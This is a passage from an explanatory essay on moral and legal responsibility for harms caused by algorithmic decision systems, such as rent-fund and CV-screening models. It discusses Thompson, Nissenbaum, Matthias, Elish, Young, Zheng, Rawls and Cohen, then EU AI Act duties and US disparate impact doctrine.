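Marta knows none of this, because all she has is a letter from the fund. Thompson called her difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. People usually blame whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, or the whole group. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask what each official caused and whether they acted willingly.

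In his later work, Thompson answers the excuses that make it look hopeless to blame individuals. One is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in large organisations because staff are interchangeable. But if it excuses the product manager who approved a release, it also excuses every colleague who would have approved it in her place, so nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had there been no other act sufficient to produce that outcome.

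Another excuse is "I had no choice", which usually means that the speaker had options but did not decide what they were. Aristotle's sea captain had to throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship, but he still made a decision. The product manager could break the contract, warn the city or say nothing, and judging her fairly means comparing what she did with the other two options.

Describing the harm precisely also helps in assigning blame. No single person caused "unfairness in housing support", but one person decided to release a model with a known fault and no warning.

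Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm an organisation does can exceed the sum of its members' faults. Suppose 500 reliable tenants with irregular hours apply to the fund in a year. The model rejects 155 of them, 95 more than it would at the other group's rate. If the vendor sells the model to 20 cities of the same size, the extra rejections rise to 1,900 a year. The manager's fault is hardly any worse than before, since she kept quiet once to meet one deadline. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a responsibility gap as this kind of mismatch, between the responsibility that theories allow us to assign and the amount we strongly intuit should be assigned. By that definition, governments and companies produced responsibility gaps long before machine learning.

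### Nissenbaum's four barriers

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. In her view, accountable people step forward and answer for the harm they are to blame for. She feared that people would do this less and less, partly because they would be honestly puzzled about who was at fault and partly because some would exploit the confusion. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, examines how machine learning has changed the four barriers to accountability that she described in 1996.

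The first barrier to accountability is the problem of "many hands": many people contribute to a system. In 1996 they included separate groups of engineers within a company, the makers of other software that a program relied on, and hardware makers. Today a developer may also start from a model that another company has already trained, which many people also built. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing a harm through such a chain as a technical challenge that people can meet.

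Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of calling every error a "bug", as if software faults were unavoidable. That excuse is more plausible now because people expect a statistical model to make some mistakes. A model that makes none has probably memorised its training examples and is likely to do badly on new ones. If a program detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy, its makers can describe each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%.

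The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a part in the death but intends nothing. Medsker and Virmani (2026) similarly object to citing a system's "autonomy", because the word hides the human decisions behind it. People can also blame mathematics. When ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias, the tool's developer pointed to the conflict between fairness criteria. That conflict is real, but someone still chose which criterion to satisfy. Cooper and colleagues add that a company can switch between excuses. It can say the model is performing within its expected error rate, call the individual decision a bug if the victim rejects that, and return to the error rate if the second excuse fails.

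The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some now also refuse independent audits, arguing that their models are trade secrets. In Marta's case, such a refusal could keep the engineer's test report hidden.

Co-design tries to make up for engineers' lack of authority by consulting the people affected, but Cooper and colleagues warn that when a system causes harm, its makers may shift blame to users who helped design it. If Marta had sat on a panel about the rent fund, the vendor could tell her that people like her had approved the model.

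These barriers can change, however. Many computer scientists traced the inequality in error rates to training data and demanded that developers correct it, rather than dismissing it as a bug or an inherent feature of statistics. A developer who doesn't check for unequal error rates is now easier to blame than one who didn't check in 1996.

### A machine that nobody controls

Thompson and Nissenbaum assume that a good enough inquiry would find people who had control and knowledge. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that an inquiry into a machine that learns might establish all the facts and still find nobody to blame.

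Matthias says that control over a machine normally passes from its maker to its user along with the instructions. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, since nobody expects candles to do that. Matthias then imagines lifts in an office tower that keep learning from the traffic in the building. One day a lift leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since they left the factory, and nobody in the building had told the lift to stay away. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap, because no one had enough control to deserve blame.

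Matthias connects the responsibility gap with a change in programmers' work. A programmer who writes every instruction can find any mistake and answer for it. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it and watch how it behaves. A system that learns on the job by trial and error has to make mistakes in order to improve. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap to avoid blaming people unjustly.

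The argument applies better to lifts than to rent decisions. The rent model learns once from old files and stays the same until somebody retrains it, so the vendor can test the same program that the city will use. The same was true of pymetrics's hiring models, which always gave the same answer to the same gameplay. The Dutch tax authority's self-learning model was closer to Matthias's lift, but a program can treat dual nationality as a risk factor only if somebody lets it use nationality.

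Unpredictability is also a weaker excuse for unfairness than for a single accident. Matthias rejects the reply that makers know how often their machines go wrong. Even if 97% of lifts perform within 1% of the best possible level, he says, that is no guarantee against errors. His argument may hold for the executive on the 34th floor, who suffered a single accident. But tenants with irregular hours are complaining about a rate, which the product manager knew even though she could not have known that Marta would be among the 31%. Similarly, a firm that sells kettles knowing that one in a thousand will catch fire is still to blame for the fires, even if it can't predict which kettles will cause them.

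One of Matthias's own examples shows how easy it is to confuse a lack of control with a good defence. A program looks for lung cancer in places that have no senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to hardly ever miss a cancer, even though this meant more false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer is not responsible when a healthy patient gets a frightening diagnosis. He may be right that the programmer deserves no blame, but the programmer did control the balance of errors. The programmer escapes blame because he chose the less dangerous error and can explain why. The product manager also made a choice, and hers is much harder to defend.

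### Replies to the gap

Oimann and Tollon report that some philosophers go further and deny that there is any gap, because they think the existing ways of attributing responsibility are good enough. Oimann and Tollon think the two sides often talk past each other because they don't spell out their assumptions. A central assumption is, roughly, about whether responsibility is a fact that exists before we blame anyone, and that blame can get right or wrong, or whether it depends on our practices of holding people to account. If responsibility comes first and requires control, a loss of control leaves a gap, but if the practices come first, a society has more room to decide who must answer for a learning machine.

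*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposedly new gap is an older problem. Either it is a case of many hands, or we should stop looking for individuals and accept that groups can be responsible. The rent case supports the first option. Finding the culprits takes a long time because so many people contributed, and the model's ability to learn adds little to the difficulty. There may even be too many responsible people, since the manager and the executive can each blame the other while Marta waits.

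Other philosophers have divided Matthias's gap into four, only one of which concerns blame. Marta may find nobody who deserves blame for her rejection. She may also find nobody who can explain it, because the caseworker doesn't understand the score. The city council may fail to get an explanation from the officials who run the fund. And the engineers may not realise that checking for such gaps is their duty. Good records of who decided what would help with the first problem, but they would not help a caseworker understand the score, which takes a simpler model or better training. The council needs the power to demand test results, and the engineers need the duty written into their jobs. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly distinguishes liability for what one has done, a duty to look after something, and a duty to justify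 oneself, and finds that the debate about AI has concentrated on the first and, to some extent, the third.

Someone can also be responsible without having been at fault. Fabio Tollon and Shannon Vallor defend this view in a 2026 chapter, which Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Tollon and Vallor think worries about responsibility gaps are overblown because people can have vicarious responsibility, responsibility for what somebody else does. People can be responsible for problems that a machine causes, just as a commander can be responsible for what soldiers do.

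The comparison is imperfect, since a commander can give orders and punish disobedience, and soldiers can also be blamed for their own crimes. But if the director of the fund is responsible for the model's decisions whoever was at fault, Marta knows whom to ask for an apology and a new decision without first having to find the vendor's test report. She might not know this under the liability model.

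Vicarious responsibility does little good, though, unless it comes with obligations. Thompson complains about leaders who "take responsibility" for a failure, suffer few consequences, and so cut short the search for the people who caused it. The Dutch government did at least face a consequence when it resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. But the next minister needs to know who let the model use nationality, and a resignation doesn't show that.

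### Blaming the nearest person

People often find someone to blame, but it may be the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure and so protecting the technology's reputation, even though the operator had little control over what the technology did. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a newspaper column on her work, mentions the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber car.

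The caseworker at the rent fund is in the same position. If a newspaper takes up Marta's story, the vendor can say that its model only advises, and the director can say that a person makes every decision. Both statements are accurate. But at eight minutes a file, the caseworker gets through 60 files in an eight-hour day. If the model recommends rejecting 25 of them and reviewing each one properly takes another 12 minutes, she would need five more hours. She also has reason to fear overruling the model, because the mistake is hers if the tenant then loses the flat. If she follows it and rejects a tenant who could have stayed, few people will ever know.

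Removing the caseworker would be no improvement. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, points out that a program cannot take in a kind of information it isn't equipped to receive. The form has no box for Marta to explain that the city itself caused her arrears, so the caseworker is the only person in the process who could hear her explanation. Blaming the caseworker would be fair if the fund gave her time to read the file, told her about the gap and did not count her overrides against her.

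Elish's cases can't show how often operators take undeserved blame, because she chose famous accidents, and cockpits differ from benefits offices. Not every operator is a crumple zone, either. Kentucky's judges had authority over bail and used it, so a judge who overruled the scores only for white defendants could not blame the software. Elish's finding is an objection to careless use of the liability model, because a careful inquiry would have excused an operator who lacked control.

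### Can an organisation be at fault?

Perhaps the blame belongs to the vendor or the city as a whole. Organisations seem to do things that their members don't. Suppose a committee of three decides whether the city should buy the rent model. Its rules require it to buy if the model is accurate enough and the vendor has tested it properly for fairness. The members vote on each point separately.

| | Accurate enough? | Properly tested? | Own view on buying |
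|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Buy |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Don't buy |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Don't buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't buy |

The city buys the model because both points have majority support, even though two of the three members think it shouldn't. Philosophers who believe in group agency use cases like this to argue that an organisation can have judgements of its own and be at fault for them. Organisations can also outlast their staff, keep records and change their rules when someone gives them a good reason, which makes them more like a person than a crowd is.

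Thompson doubts that much depends on whether organisations are moral agents. A government can fine or condemn a company either way, and the company is usually better able than any employee to pay compensation and put things right. But he rejects blaming only the organisation, because its members are then either all equally to blame, the labeller as much as the executive, or all excused. Individuals also end up paying, since a fine on the vendor costs its owners money and a fine on the city may come out of the budget that pays people's rent arrears.

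Leaving individuals out also makes it harder to prevent the next failure. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for deciding not to assign individual blame. Its report uses phrases such as "information was not shared", which don't tell reformers who should have shared it. An inquiry needs to find out who did what even if nobody wants to punish anyone. In the committee's case, it might usefully find that members 2 and 3 both opposed the purchase and the rules didn't require anyone to ask them about it.

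Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to monitor how an organisation works and to change it, or recommend changes, when its structure is likely to cause harm. If they fail, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the harm. In Marta's city, one officer could receive every vendor's test results and have the power to switch a model off. The officer needs to be independent of the managers who want the model, but also needs the inside knowledge that comes from working with them, and Thompson admits that these two requirements conflict. He also admits that it is ironic to address the problem of many hands by adding more people.

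### Does "the system" excuse the people in it?

If an inquiry finds "the system" responsible for Marta's rejection, the finding may mean only that many causes combined. Most harms have many causes, and that excuses nobody, because a person can be to blame for one of them. The finding may instead mean that the vendor or the city is at fault as an organisation, which leaves open how much of the fault its members share. It excuses everyone only if each person lacked control or had a good excuse for not knowing, and an inquiry has to establish that one person at a time. The labeller meets this condition, but the product manager, who had read the test report, does not.

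A bad system can still lessen a person's blame. The manager worked to a deadline she had not set, for an employer that rewarded speed. Thompson treats control as a matter of degree, so the manager deserves less blame than someone who hid the gap under no pressure. But the executive created the pressure and had more freedom than she did, so in this case part of the blame shifts to him.

Sometimes no one can be blamed. Suppose the executive set short deadlines because cities choose the fastest bidder, cities do so because their councils have cut the staff who could have managed a longer project, and the councils made those cuts because voters wanted lower taxes. At each step, an inquiry may find someone who did their job in the ordinary way and could not have foreseen Marta's rejection. Young developed her alternative to the liability model for harms of this kind.

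## What do people owe when no one alone caused the injustice?

Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who helps keep an unjust process going shares the duty to change it. She developed it by asking what shoppers owe the people who sew their clothes.

### Shoppers and sweatshops

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, traces an order from the American retailer J.C. Penney through an importer to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hires a contractor, who divides the work among small factories and people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. In sweatshops that supply this trade, most workers are women and girls, some as young as 13. They typically work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, and their wages often come to less than 6% of the shop price.

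A factory owner who cheats or beats workers deserves punishment. But many owners are close to bankruptcy and would lose orders to competitors if they paid workers more. Young expects two new factories to open for each one that closes, so punishing one owner changes little.

In the liability model, a harm is a break in an acceptable routine, as a robbery is. Young asks whether the routine itself is acceptable. Clothing companies normally give more attention and money to advertising than to safe factories, and unemployment near the factories is normally so high that every bad job attracts several applicants. A robbery is also over by the time anyone looks for the robber, but the clothing trade will keep harming workers unless people change it. Young assigns responsibility mainly to bring about that change.

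She says that people share this duty, in a sense she adapts from the philosopher Larry May. A corporation can be collectively responsible for something even though none of its members is, but when people share a responsibility, each of them is personally responsible in part, because nobody can separate out what each one contributed. No one can meet the duty alone. A shopper who gives up sweatshop clothes doesn't shorten anyone's working day, so she has to persuade others, join a campaign or press for a law.

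The workers share the duty, because they know the most about the factories and have the strongest interest in changing them. But where bosses fire or beat people who organise, workers can do little without outside support.

Young also thinks her model works better in public argument, because people who feel accused look for someone else to blame, and in a long supply chain they can always find someone.

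### Who should do what?

If millions of people share a duty, each of them needs to know which part to take on. The fuller version of Young's article, *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), starts to answer this, and she takes it further in *Responsibility for Justice*, a book that appeared in 2011, after her death. She proposes four considerations:

- Power. People who can change the process should try to.
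- Privilege. People who benefit from the process but can't change it should use their greater resources to change their own habits and support others' efforts.
- Interest. People whom the process harms should make their situation known and organise.
- Collective ability. People who belong to an organisation, such as a union or a church, should direct it towards the problem.

In a talk summarised by the Carnegie Council, Young said the considerations help people decide where to put their energies, "given that one cannot do everything about all things".

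Lin and Chen apply the model to AI bias and hold nearly everyone responsible, from chief executives and engineers to governments and ordinary people. Ordinary people contribute by using services that rely on AI and by letting others decide how companies build them. Other writers have said that AI concerns all citizens because they have a stake in it. Lin and Chen add that ordinary people are also agents. They may demand explanations of decisions that affect them, but they also have a responsibility to act because they help sustain the process.

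They divide that work along the four stages of building a model.

| Stage | What Lin and Chen recommend | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Study existing inequalities, involve marginalised groups in the choice, and check which groups the money goes to | Social scientists, companies that can recruit more widely, and institutions that fund research |
| Preparing the data | Use representative records, and question what counts as the right answer | Developers, and institutions that can collect and share better records |
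| Building and testing | Examine the social background of each feature, and let the people affected help to choose the measures of success | Developers and members of the public |
| Use | Check that the model suits the people it will score, then keep measuring its effects and adjust it | Lawmakers who enforce the checks, owners who pay for them, and developers who carry them out |

The public can do its part through assemblies of randomly chosen citizens. In 2019 Britain's National Institute for Health Research organised two citizens' juries, whose members spent several days learning about AI and discussing how much accuracy they would give up for a system whose decisions could be explained. Their answers differed from one use to another, which an engineer could not have found out by picking one trade-off for every product.

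The last column is the weakest part of the scheme. Lin and Chen list actions but identify who should take them only in the surrounding discussion, often as a whole category such as "policymakers". The list doesn't help a developer whose company refuses to pay for monitoring. To work out what that developer should do, one has to apply Young's considerations to their particular situation.

### One engineer at a hiring software firm

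Suppose an engineer named Leila works for a firm whose model screens CVs for 40 shops and warehouses. The model learned from the employers' past hiring, and it gives lower scores to applicants who have been out of work for more than a year. Many of these applicants left work to look after a child or a parent because paid care would have cost more than they earned. Suppose also that the law allows employers to prefer applicants without gaps in employment, and that each employer sees only its own applicants.

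Leila looks at people who applied to at least five of the 40 employers last year. Of 2,000 with a long gap, 600 got no interview anywhere. Of 2,000 equally experienced people without a gap, 200 got none. She didn't choose the feature, and no employer meant to shut carers out of the city's shops.

Leila has little power over the product. Her director could remove the feature for all 40 employers at once, which no single employer could do. But Leila writes the quarterly test report, so she can include both figures and the results of a version that ignores gaps, and make sure the director reads it.

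She has considerable privilege. Every sale helps pay her salary, and she got her own job through a friend, without passing a screen like the one she maintains. If her director gets tired of hearing about the figures, she can find other work more easily than a carer with a two-year gap, so she can risk raising the matter again if nothing happens.

The 600 have the strongest interest in a change, but each knows only that several employers said no, so they can't organise until someone tells them they share a problem. Leila can press the firm to tell applicants which system screened them, and to pay some carers to comment on the new version before its release. Young reports research suggesting that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail, or even harm workers, when workers have no real part in them.

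Leila's collective ability comes from her colleagues and her professional association. If her firm alone drops the feature, a competitor can promise steadier staff and take its customers. A rule that applied to every vendor would remove that pressure. Leila can't make that rule herself, but the association can propose it to a regulator and use her figures as evidence.

She doesn't have to resign or solve the shortage of affordable care. She shares responsibility for the shortage with millions of other voters, and a minister can do far more about it than she can.

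Leila's count also brings her closer to blame, because she can no longer honestly say that she didn't know. If she deletes the figures to avoid trouble, she does what the product manager did with the rent model's test results.

### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

If nearly everyone shares a duty, nobody may feel bound by it. If a million people in Leila's city have used a website that relies on a screening model, each may feel only a millionth of the responsibility. Young replies that people with more power to influence the process have more responsibility. So Leila's director owes much more than someone who once uploaded a CV.

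When people share responsibility for an injustice, each can wait for another to start. Young knew that people often call such problems "not their job". She answered that governments won't act unless citizens press them, which is true, but somebody still has to press first. Thompson's proposal to appoint people in advance to watch over an organisation would help. For example, a regulator could require every vendor to have one officer who counts repeated rejections. Everyone else would then have the lighter task of checking that the officer exists and does the job.

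Lin and Chen mention a related criticism from the philosopher Anne Schwenkenbecher, that Young leaves the shared duty too unspecific. In *Structural Injustice and Massively Shared Obligations*, Schwenkenbecher argues that scattered strangers can often carry out distributive actions, in which people do their parts separately and the parts add up. For example, the 600 rejected carers could each ask Leila's firm for their score without ever meeting. Ordinary citizens can therefore have duties to take part in such actions, but she concludes that these duties are collective only in a fairly weak sense.

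Strangers acting separately can't negotiate a common rule for all vendors. Belić and Božac argue in *Structural Injustice, Shared Obligations, and Global Civil Society* that campaigning organisations make the shared duty more definite, because they set goals and act on them. People then have a duty to support these organisations and are not entirely free to choose whether to join in. If a carers' charity campaigns for a rule on career gaps, it is harder for Leila to say she would rather help in her own way. But if a second charity wants the city to ban screening models altogether, she has to judge for herself which one to support.

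### Does failing the duty earn blame?

Young insisted that her kind of responsibility is not about blame. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that it must eventually lead to blame, because someone who has a responsibility and never takes it up is guilty of neglecting it once the time to act has passed.

The philosopher Robin Zheng answers this objection in *Bias, Structure, and Injustice* by arguing that nobody could act on every injustice for which they are partly responsible. Zheng also argues that it is never too late to act, because the duty lasts as long as the injustice does.

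The answer works for the general duty but not for the specific ones. Leila had no set date for ending the exclusion of carers, but her test report had a due date. If she left the figures out for no good reason, Nussbaum is right that she is at fault. Young can accept this and still hold her main claim that people can acquire such duties without having done anything wrong, but she loses some of the practical advantage of not accusing anyone.

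Zheng's *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* distinguishes summative criticism, which passes a final judgement on how someone performed, from formative criticism, which aims only to help them improve. A teacher gives summative criticism by grading an exam and formative criticism by commenting on a draft. A colleague who asks Leila whether she has thought of counting repeated rejections is offering formative criticism. If she counts them and hides the result, summative criticism becomes appropriate.

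### What counts as taking part?

Another critic on Lin and Chen's list, Mattias Gunnemyr, argues that taking part in an unjust process is neither necessary nor sufficient for a duty to change it. Suppose a researcher in another country, who has never built, bought or used a screening model, studies the firm's records and notices the 600 carers. It would be odd to say that she owes nothing if one email to the right regulator would help. Suppose also that one of the 600 works nights and looks after her father by day. She takes part in the process every time she applies for a job, but it would be cruel to tell her that she is neglecting a duty to reform it.

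Young could reply that people have a lot of discretion over how they meet the duty, so the carer might meet it just by describing her experience to a journalist. That helps with the carer's case but not the researcher's. It is also hard to see why ability should have no bearing on who owes anything when it guides what people owe in most of Young's considerations.

Kahn (2018) keeps the idea of connection but applies it to the future, arguing that people who are likely to contribute to an injustice unless something changes can owe reasonable precautions now. This applies to Leila, who will retrain the model next spring, but not to the researcher, who has no past or future connection to the injustice. The better conclusion is that people can have the duty either because they take part or because they can easily help. Leila has it for both reasons. The dispute matters more for outsiders who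 have evidence and for people the system has already worn out.

### Doing a job well

Another engineer may accept all this and still think that reforming the labour market is not his job. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, thinks Young makes this view too easy to hold. Young's considerations leave open how much time and effort anyone owes. They can also conflict for one person, such as an engineer who is well paid but would lose her visa if the firm dismissed her.

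Zheng's alternative, the role-ideal model, starts from social roles such as parent, teacher, engineer or citizen. A role is a set of expectations that come from someone's relationships with other people, who enforce them with rewards and penalties. A role-ideal is a person's own idea of how to fill the role well. For example, one teacher may think a good teacher keeps a professional distance and takes attendance, while another may think a good teacher jokes with students and doesn't mind absences.

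Young ties responsibility to what people's actions help to cause, so Leila's neighbour could object that the screening model would run just as well without him. On Zheng's account this doesn't matter, because the hiring system consists of recruiters, managers and engineers performing their roles, and his work is part of it whether or not it changes the result.

Zheng then argues that working against injustice is already everyone's job, because everyone is supposed to perform their roles well. A good parent who is choosing a school thinks about what the choice teaches the child, and may visit neighbourhoods that other parents rule out. A good teacher asks what economic conditions prevent students from learning. Zheng describes people who act on such thoughts as pushing the boundaries of their roles. Each person who does this makes it easier for the next. A sympathetic university dean has more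 room to act once professors have signed an open letter, and Leila's director has more room once the figures are in a report that the board will read.

The model is demanding because it covers every role a person has, but it requires few extra hours. Leila, for example, has to write the test report anyway. Others can hold her to the duty without accusing her of anything, by reminding her of it or assigning her the task, as a school might require a teacher to broaden a syllabus.

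Some roles are unjust in themselves, and Zheng argues that filling such a role well can mean working to abolish it. People also disagree about what a good citizen or a good engineer does. Zheng accepts that the model can't settle this disagreement. Under the model, people only have to face the question.

This is a bigger problem for engineers than for teachers or doctors. A doctor's role includes a relationship with patients, who expect things of her. Leila has relationships with her director, her colleagues and the employers who buy the product, but none with the applicants. Her neighbour can sincerely believe that a good engineer delivers what the client ordered, on time. Nobody he deals with at work expects anything else of him.

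A professional code could name applicants among the people engineers owe something to. But a code alone may do little, as in the experiment Green cites. This may be because, by Zheng's own definition, expectations become part of a role only when other people enforce them.

### Does attention to individuals hide the structure?

Focusing on what one engineer owes might distract from the system that employs her. The philosopher Sally Haslanger raised this worry in 2015 about research on implicit bias, meaning prejudices that people hold without being aware of them. As Zheng reports the argument, many unequal outcomes arise without prejudice, so ending prejudice would not prevent them. For example, a couple decides that the wife will look after the baby because only she gets parental leave, and her income falls behind her husband's. A man loses his job because the city, short of money, cancels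 the bus that took him to work.

The rejected carers are in a similar position. A course on implicit bias for Leila's team would leave the feature in the model.

Zheng accepts this account of the causes but defends a focus on individuals. Like Young, Zheng separates blame from the duty to put something right. Blame requires that an action be attributable to someone, which depends on factors such as how freely they acted. People are accountable when they have a share of the repair work, which they can have simply because of their position. Haslanger's criticism applies to attributability. Structures also exist only because people keep acting in ways that sustain them, so change has to begin with people who decide to act differently.

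Trade unions have a method for getting workers to decide whether to act that does not require finding them at fault. An organiser visits a worker and spends about 70% of the conversation listening. She asks what the job is like, who decides the conditions and what would have to change. Then she asks for something small, such as wearing a badge or coming to a meeting.

A similar conversation at Leila's firm would start by asking who decided to count career gaps and who could reverse that decision. It might end with a letter signed by twelve engineers, which a director would find harder to ignore than a complaint from one. Haslanger is right that examining engineers' attitudes is mostly a distraction here, but asking them what they could do together brings the discussion back to the structure.

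### Rawls, Cohen and the engineer's desk

Political philosophers had a similar dispute over whether justice applies to institutions or to personal choices. Rawls called justice "the first virtue of social institutions". McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, observes that people have since tended to see the state's institutions as the main agent of justice. Building on Young, she argues that everyone is an agent of justice, with a responsibility to take part in global civil society.

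For Rawls, the principles of social justice apply to the basic structure of society. If that structure is just, people may pursue their own aims within it. Individuals also have a duty to support just institutions, and to help set them up when doing so is little burden to them. One reason for dividing responsibility this way is that individuals can't see the distant effects of their actions, just as the designers in Franke's example couldn't.

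On this reading, Leila should obey hiring law, be honest about her product and support better laws. If existing rules shut carers out of work, the legislature should change the rules or pay for care. Her choice between two lawful screens is not in itself a question of social justice.

G. A. Cohen, a philosopher who sympathised with much of Rawls's egalitarianism, thought this let individuals off too lightly. Suppose the city wants Leila to build a tool that helps unemployed people find work. She would gladly do the job for $70,000 a year and live well on it, but she holds out for $100,000, and the city pays the difference by employing fewer advisers. A follower of Rawls's difference principle can defend the higher salary, because the unemployed are better off with the tool than without it. Cohen replied that the extra $30,000 is necessary only because Leila refuses to work for less. If she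 really believed that inequalities should benefit the worst off, she could not justify her demand to the people who lost their adviser.

Cohen concluded that a just society needs both just laws and an ethos of justice that guides people's everyday choices. Rawls's defenders answered that his principles were meant for institutions, not personal decisions. Cohen replied that Rawls singled out institutions because they affect people's lives so deeply, but that customs no law enforces, such as leaving the housework to wives, do so too. Cohen did allow people to favour their own interests to a reasonable degree, so Leila can keep a decent salary and her free evenings.

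On Cohen's reading, justice applies to an engineer's own choices. If two screens are equally accurate and one selects more carers for interview, Leila has a reason of justice to prefer it even before any law requires it. Cohen's argument doesn't give her authority over other people's money, though, so if the fairer screen would cost the 40 employers something, they should know before she switches.

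Young agrees with Rawls that the injustice lies in the structure, and with Cohen that private people have duties of justice too. She disagrees with Rawls about where those duties come from. He developed his principles for the members of a single society. Young thinks that people owe one another fair terms as soon as their activities are connected, and that they create political institutions partly to meet those duties. The difference would matter if Leila's firm sold its model to warehouses in a country with no law on hiring software. Rawls's principles of social justice would not apply to her dealings with applicants there, although she would still have to respect their human rights. On Young's account, she would have the same reason to count their rejections as she has to count rejections at home.

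## How does the law divide responsibility between developers and deployers?

If Leila's firm sold the same CV-screening model in Hamburg, Denver and New York, its legal duties would differ in each city. In all three, the duties fall on the firm and the employers who buy from it, and almost none fall on Leila. Legislators have mostly divided these duties between the developer, which knows how it trained the model, and the deployer, which knows whom it is judging and what happens to them. In 2026, lawmakers and agencies postponed, replaced or stopped enforcing several of the most important rules.

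### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a high-risk AI system, which it calls the provider, to show that the system is safe before selling it, much as older European laws require of manufacturers of lifts and toys. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and deciding who is eligible for public benefits, so it very probably covers Marta's welfare model.

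Article 10 requires the provider's training and test records to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps against them. Amsterdam's training records left out nearly everyone caseworkers had trusted, so the city would have struggled to show that the records were representative. The provider also has to design the system so that a person can overrule or stop it. It must tell the deployer about known risks, so the product manager who kept quiet about the rent model's unequal rejection rates would have put her company in breach.

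The deployer has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and stop using it if it proves dangerous. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a fund gives a caseworker eight minutes a file and tells her nothing about the model's flaws, the fund is at fault under this rule, not the caseworker. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, though each country decides whether to fine its public bodies.

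Some deployers must also assess how a system could affect people's rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score credit or price life and health insurance, but not to a shop that buys Leila's model. Deployers must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow and how they would respond, then send the results to a regulator. The duty doesn't require a city to consult welfare recipients or abandon a project that looks harmful, so Amsterdam could have completed an assessment and still overruled its recipients' council.

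A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on another company's system, changes the system substantially or uses it for a new high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A city that builds its own model, as Amsterdam did, is both provider and deployer.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its staff updated in October 2026. For AI inside regulated products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay is that standards bodies missed their deadlines for the official standards that the EU accepts as a presumption of compliance when developers follow them. They published the first, on quality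 management, in October 2026.

The amendment also simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*), but the duties on risk management, data and human oversight stay the same (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that Brussels merely bought itself time. The missing standards matter a good deal for fairness because "sufficiently representative" has no numerical threshold, and the experts who write the standards will settle much of what it means in practice.

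Two older European rules already apply. The EU's race equality directive of 2000 prohibits neutral rules that put people of some ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can justify them. The directive covers social protection as well as jobs, but not differences of treatment based on nationality. The second, a data protection rule, restricts fully automated decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency, Schufa, itself makes such a decision when it calculates a score on which a lender then relies heavily. A company that supplies scores therefore can't always avoid responsibility by saying that the lender made the decision.

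### Unequal effects without intent

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. Its main legal tool against unfair models is an older doctrine called disparate impact, which comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass in two tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The Court held that this was unlawful whatever the company had intended. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main law on job discrimination.

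A case goes through three steps. The two equally accurate hiring screens from the discussion of engineers' choices show how the burden of proof moves:

1. The rejected applicants show that a particular practice causes a disparity. Screen 1 interviewed 64% of group A and 36% of group B.
2. The employer has to prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It can point out that 80 of the 100 people whom Screen 1 picked were qualified.
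3. The applicants can still win by showing that an alternative with less disparity would have served the employer's needs, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Screen 2 is such an alternative, because it also finds 80 qualified people but narrows the gap to 12 points.

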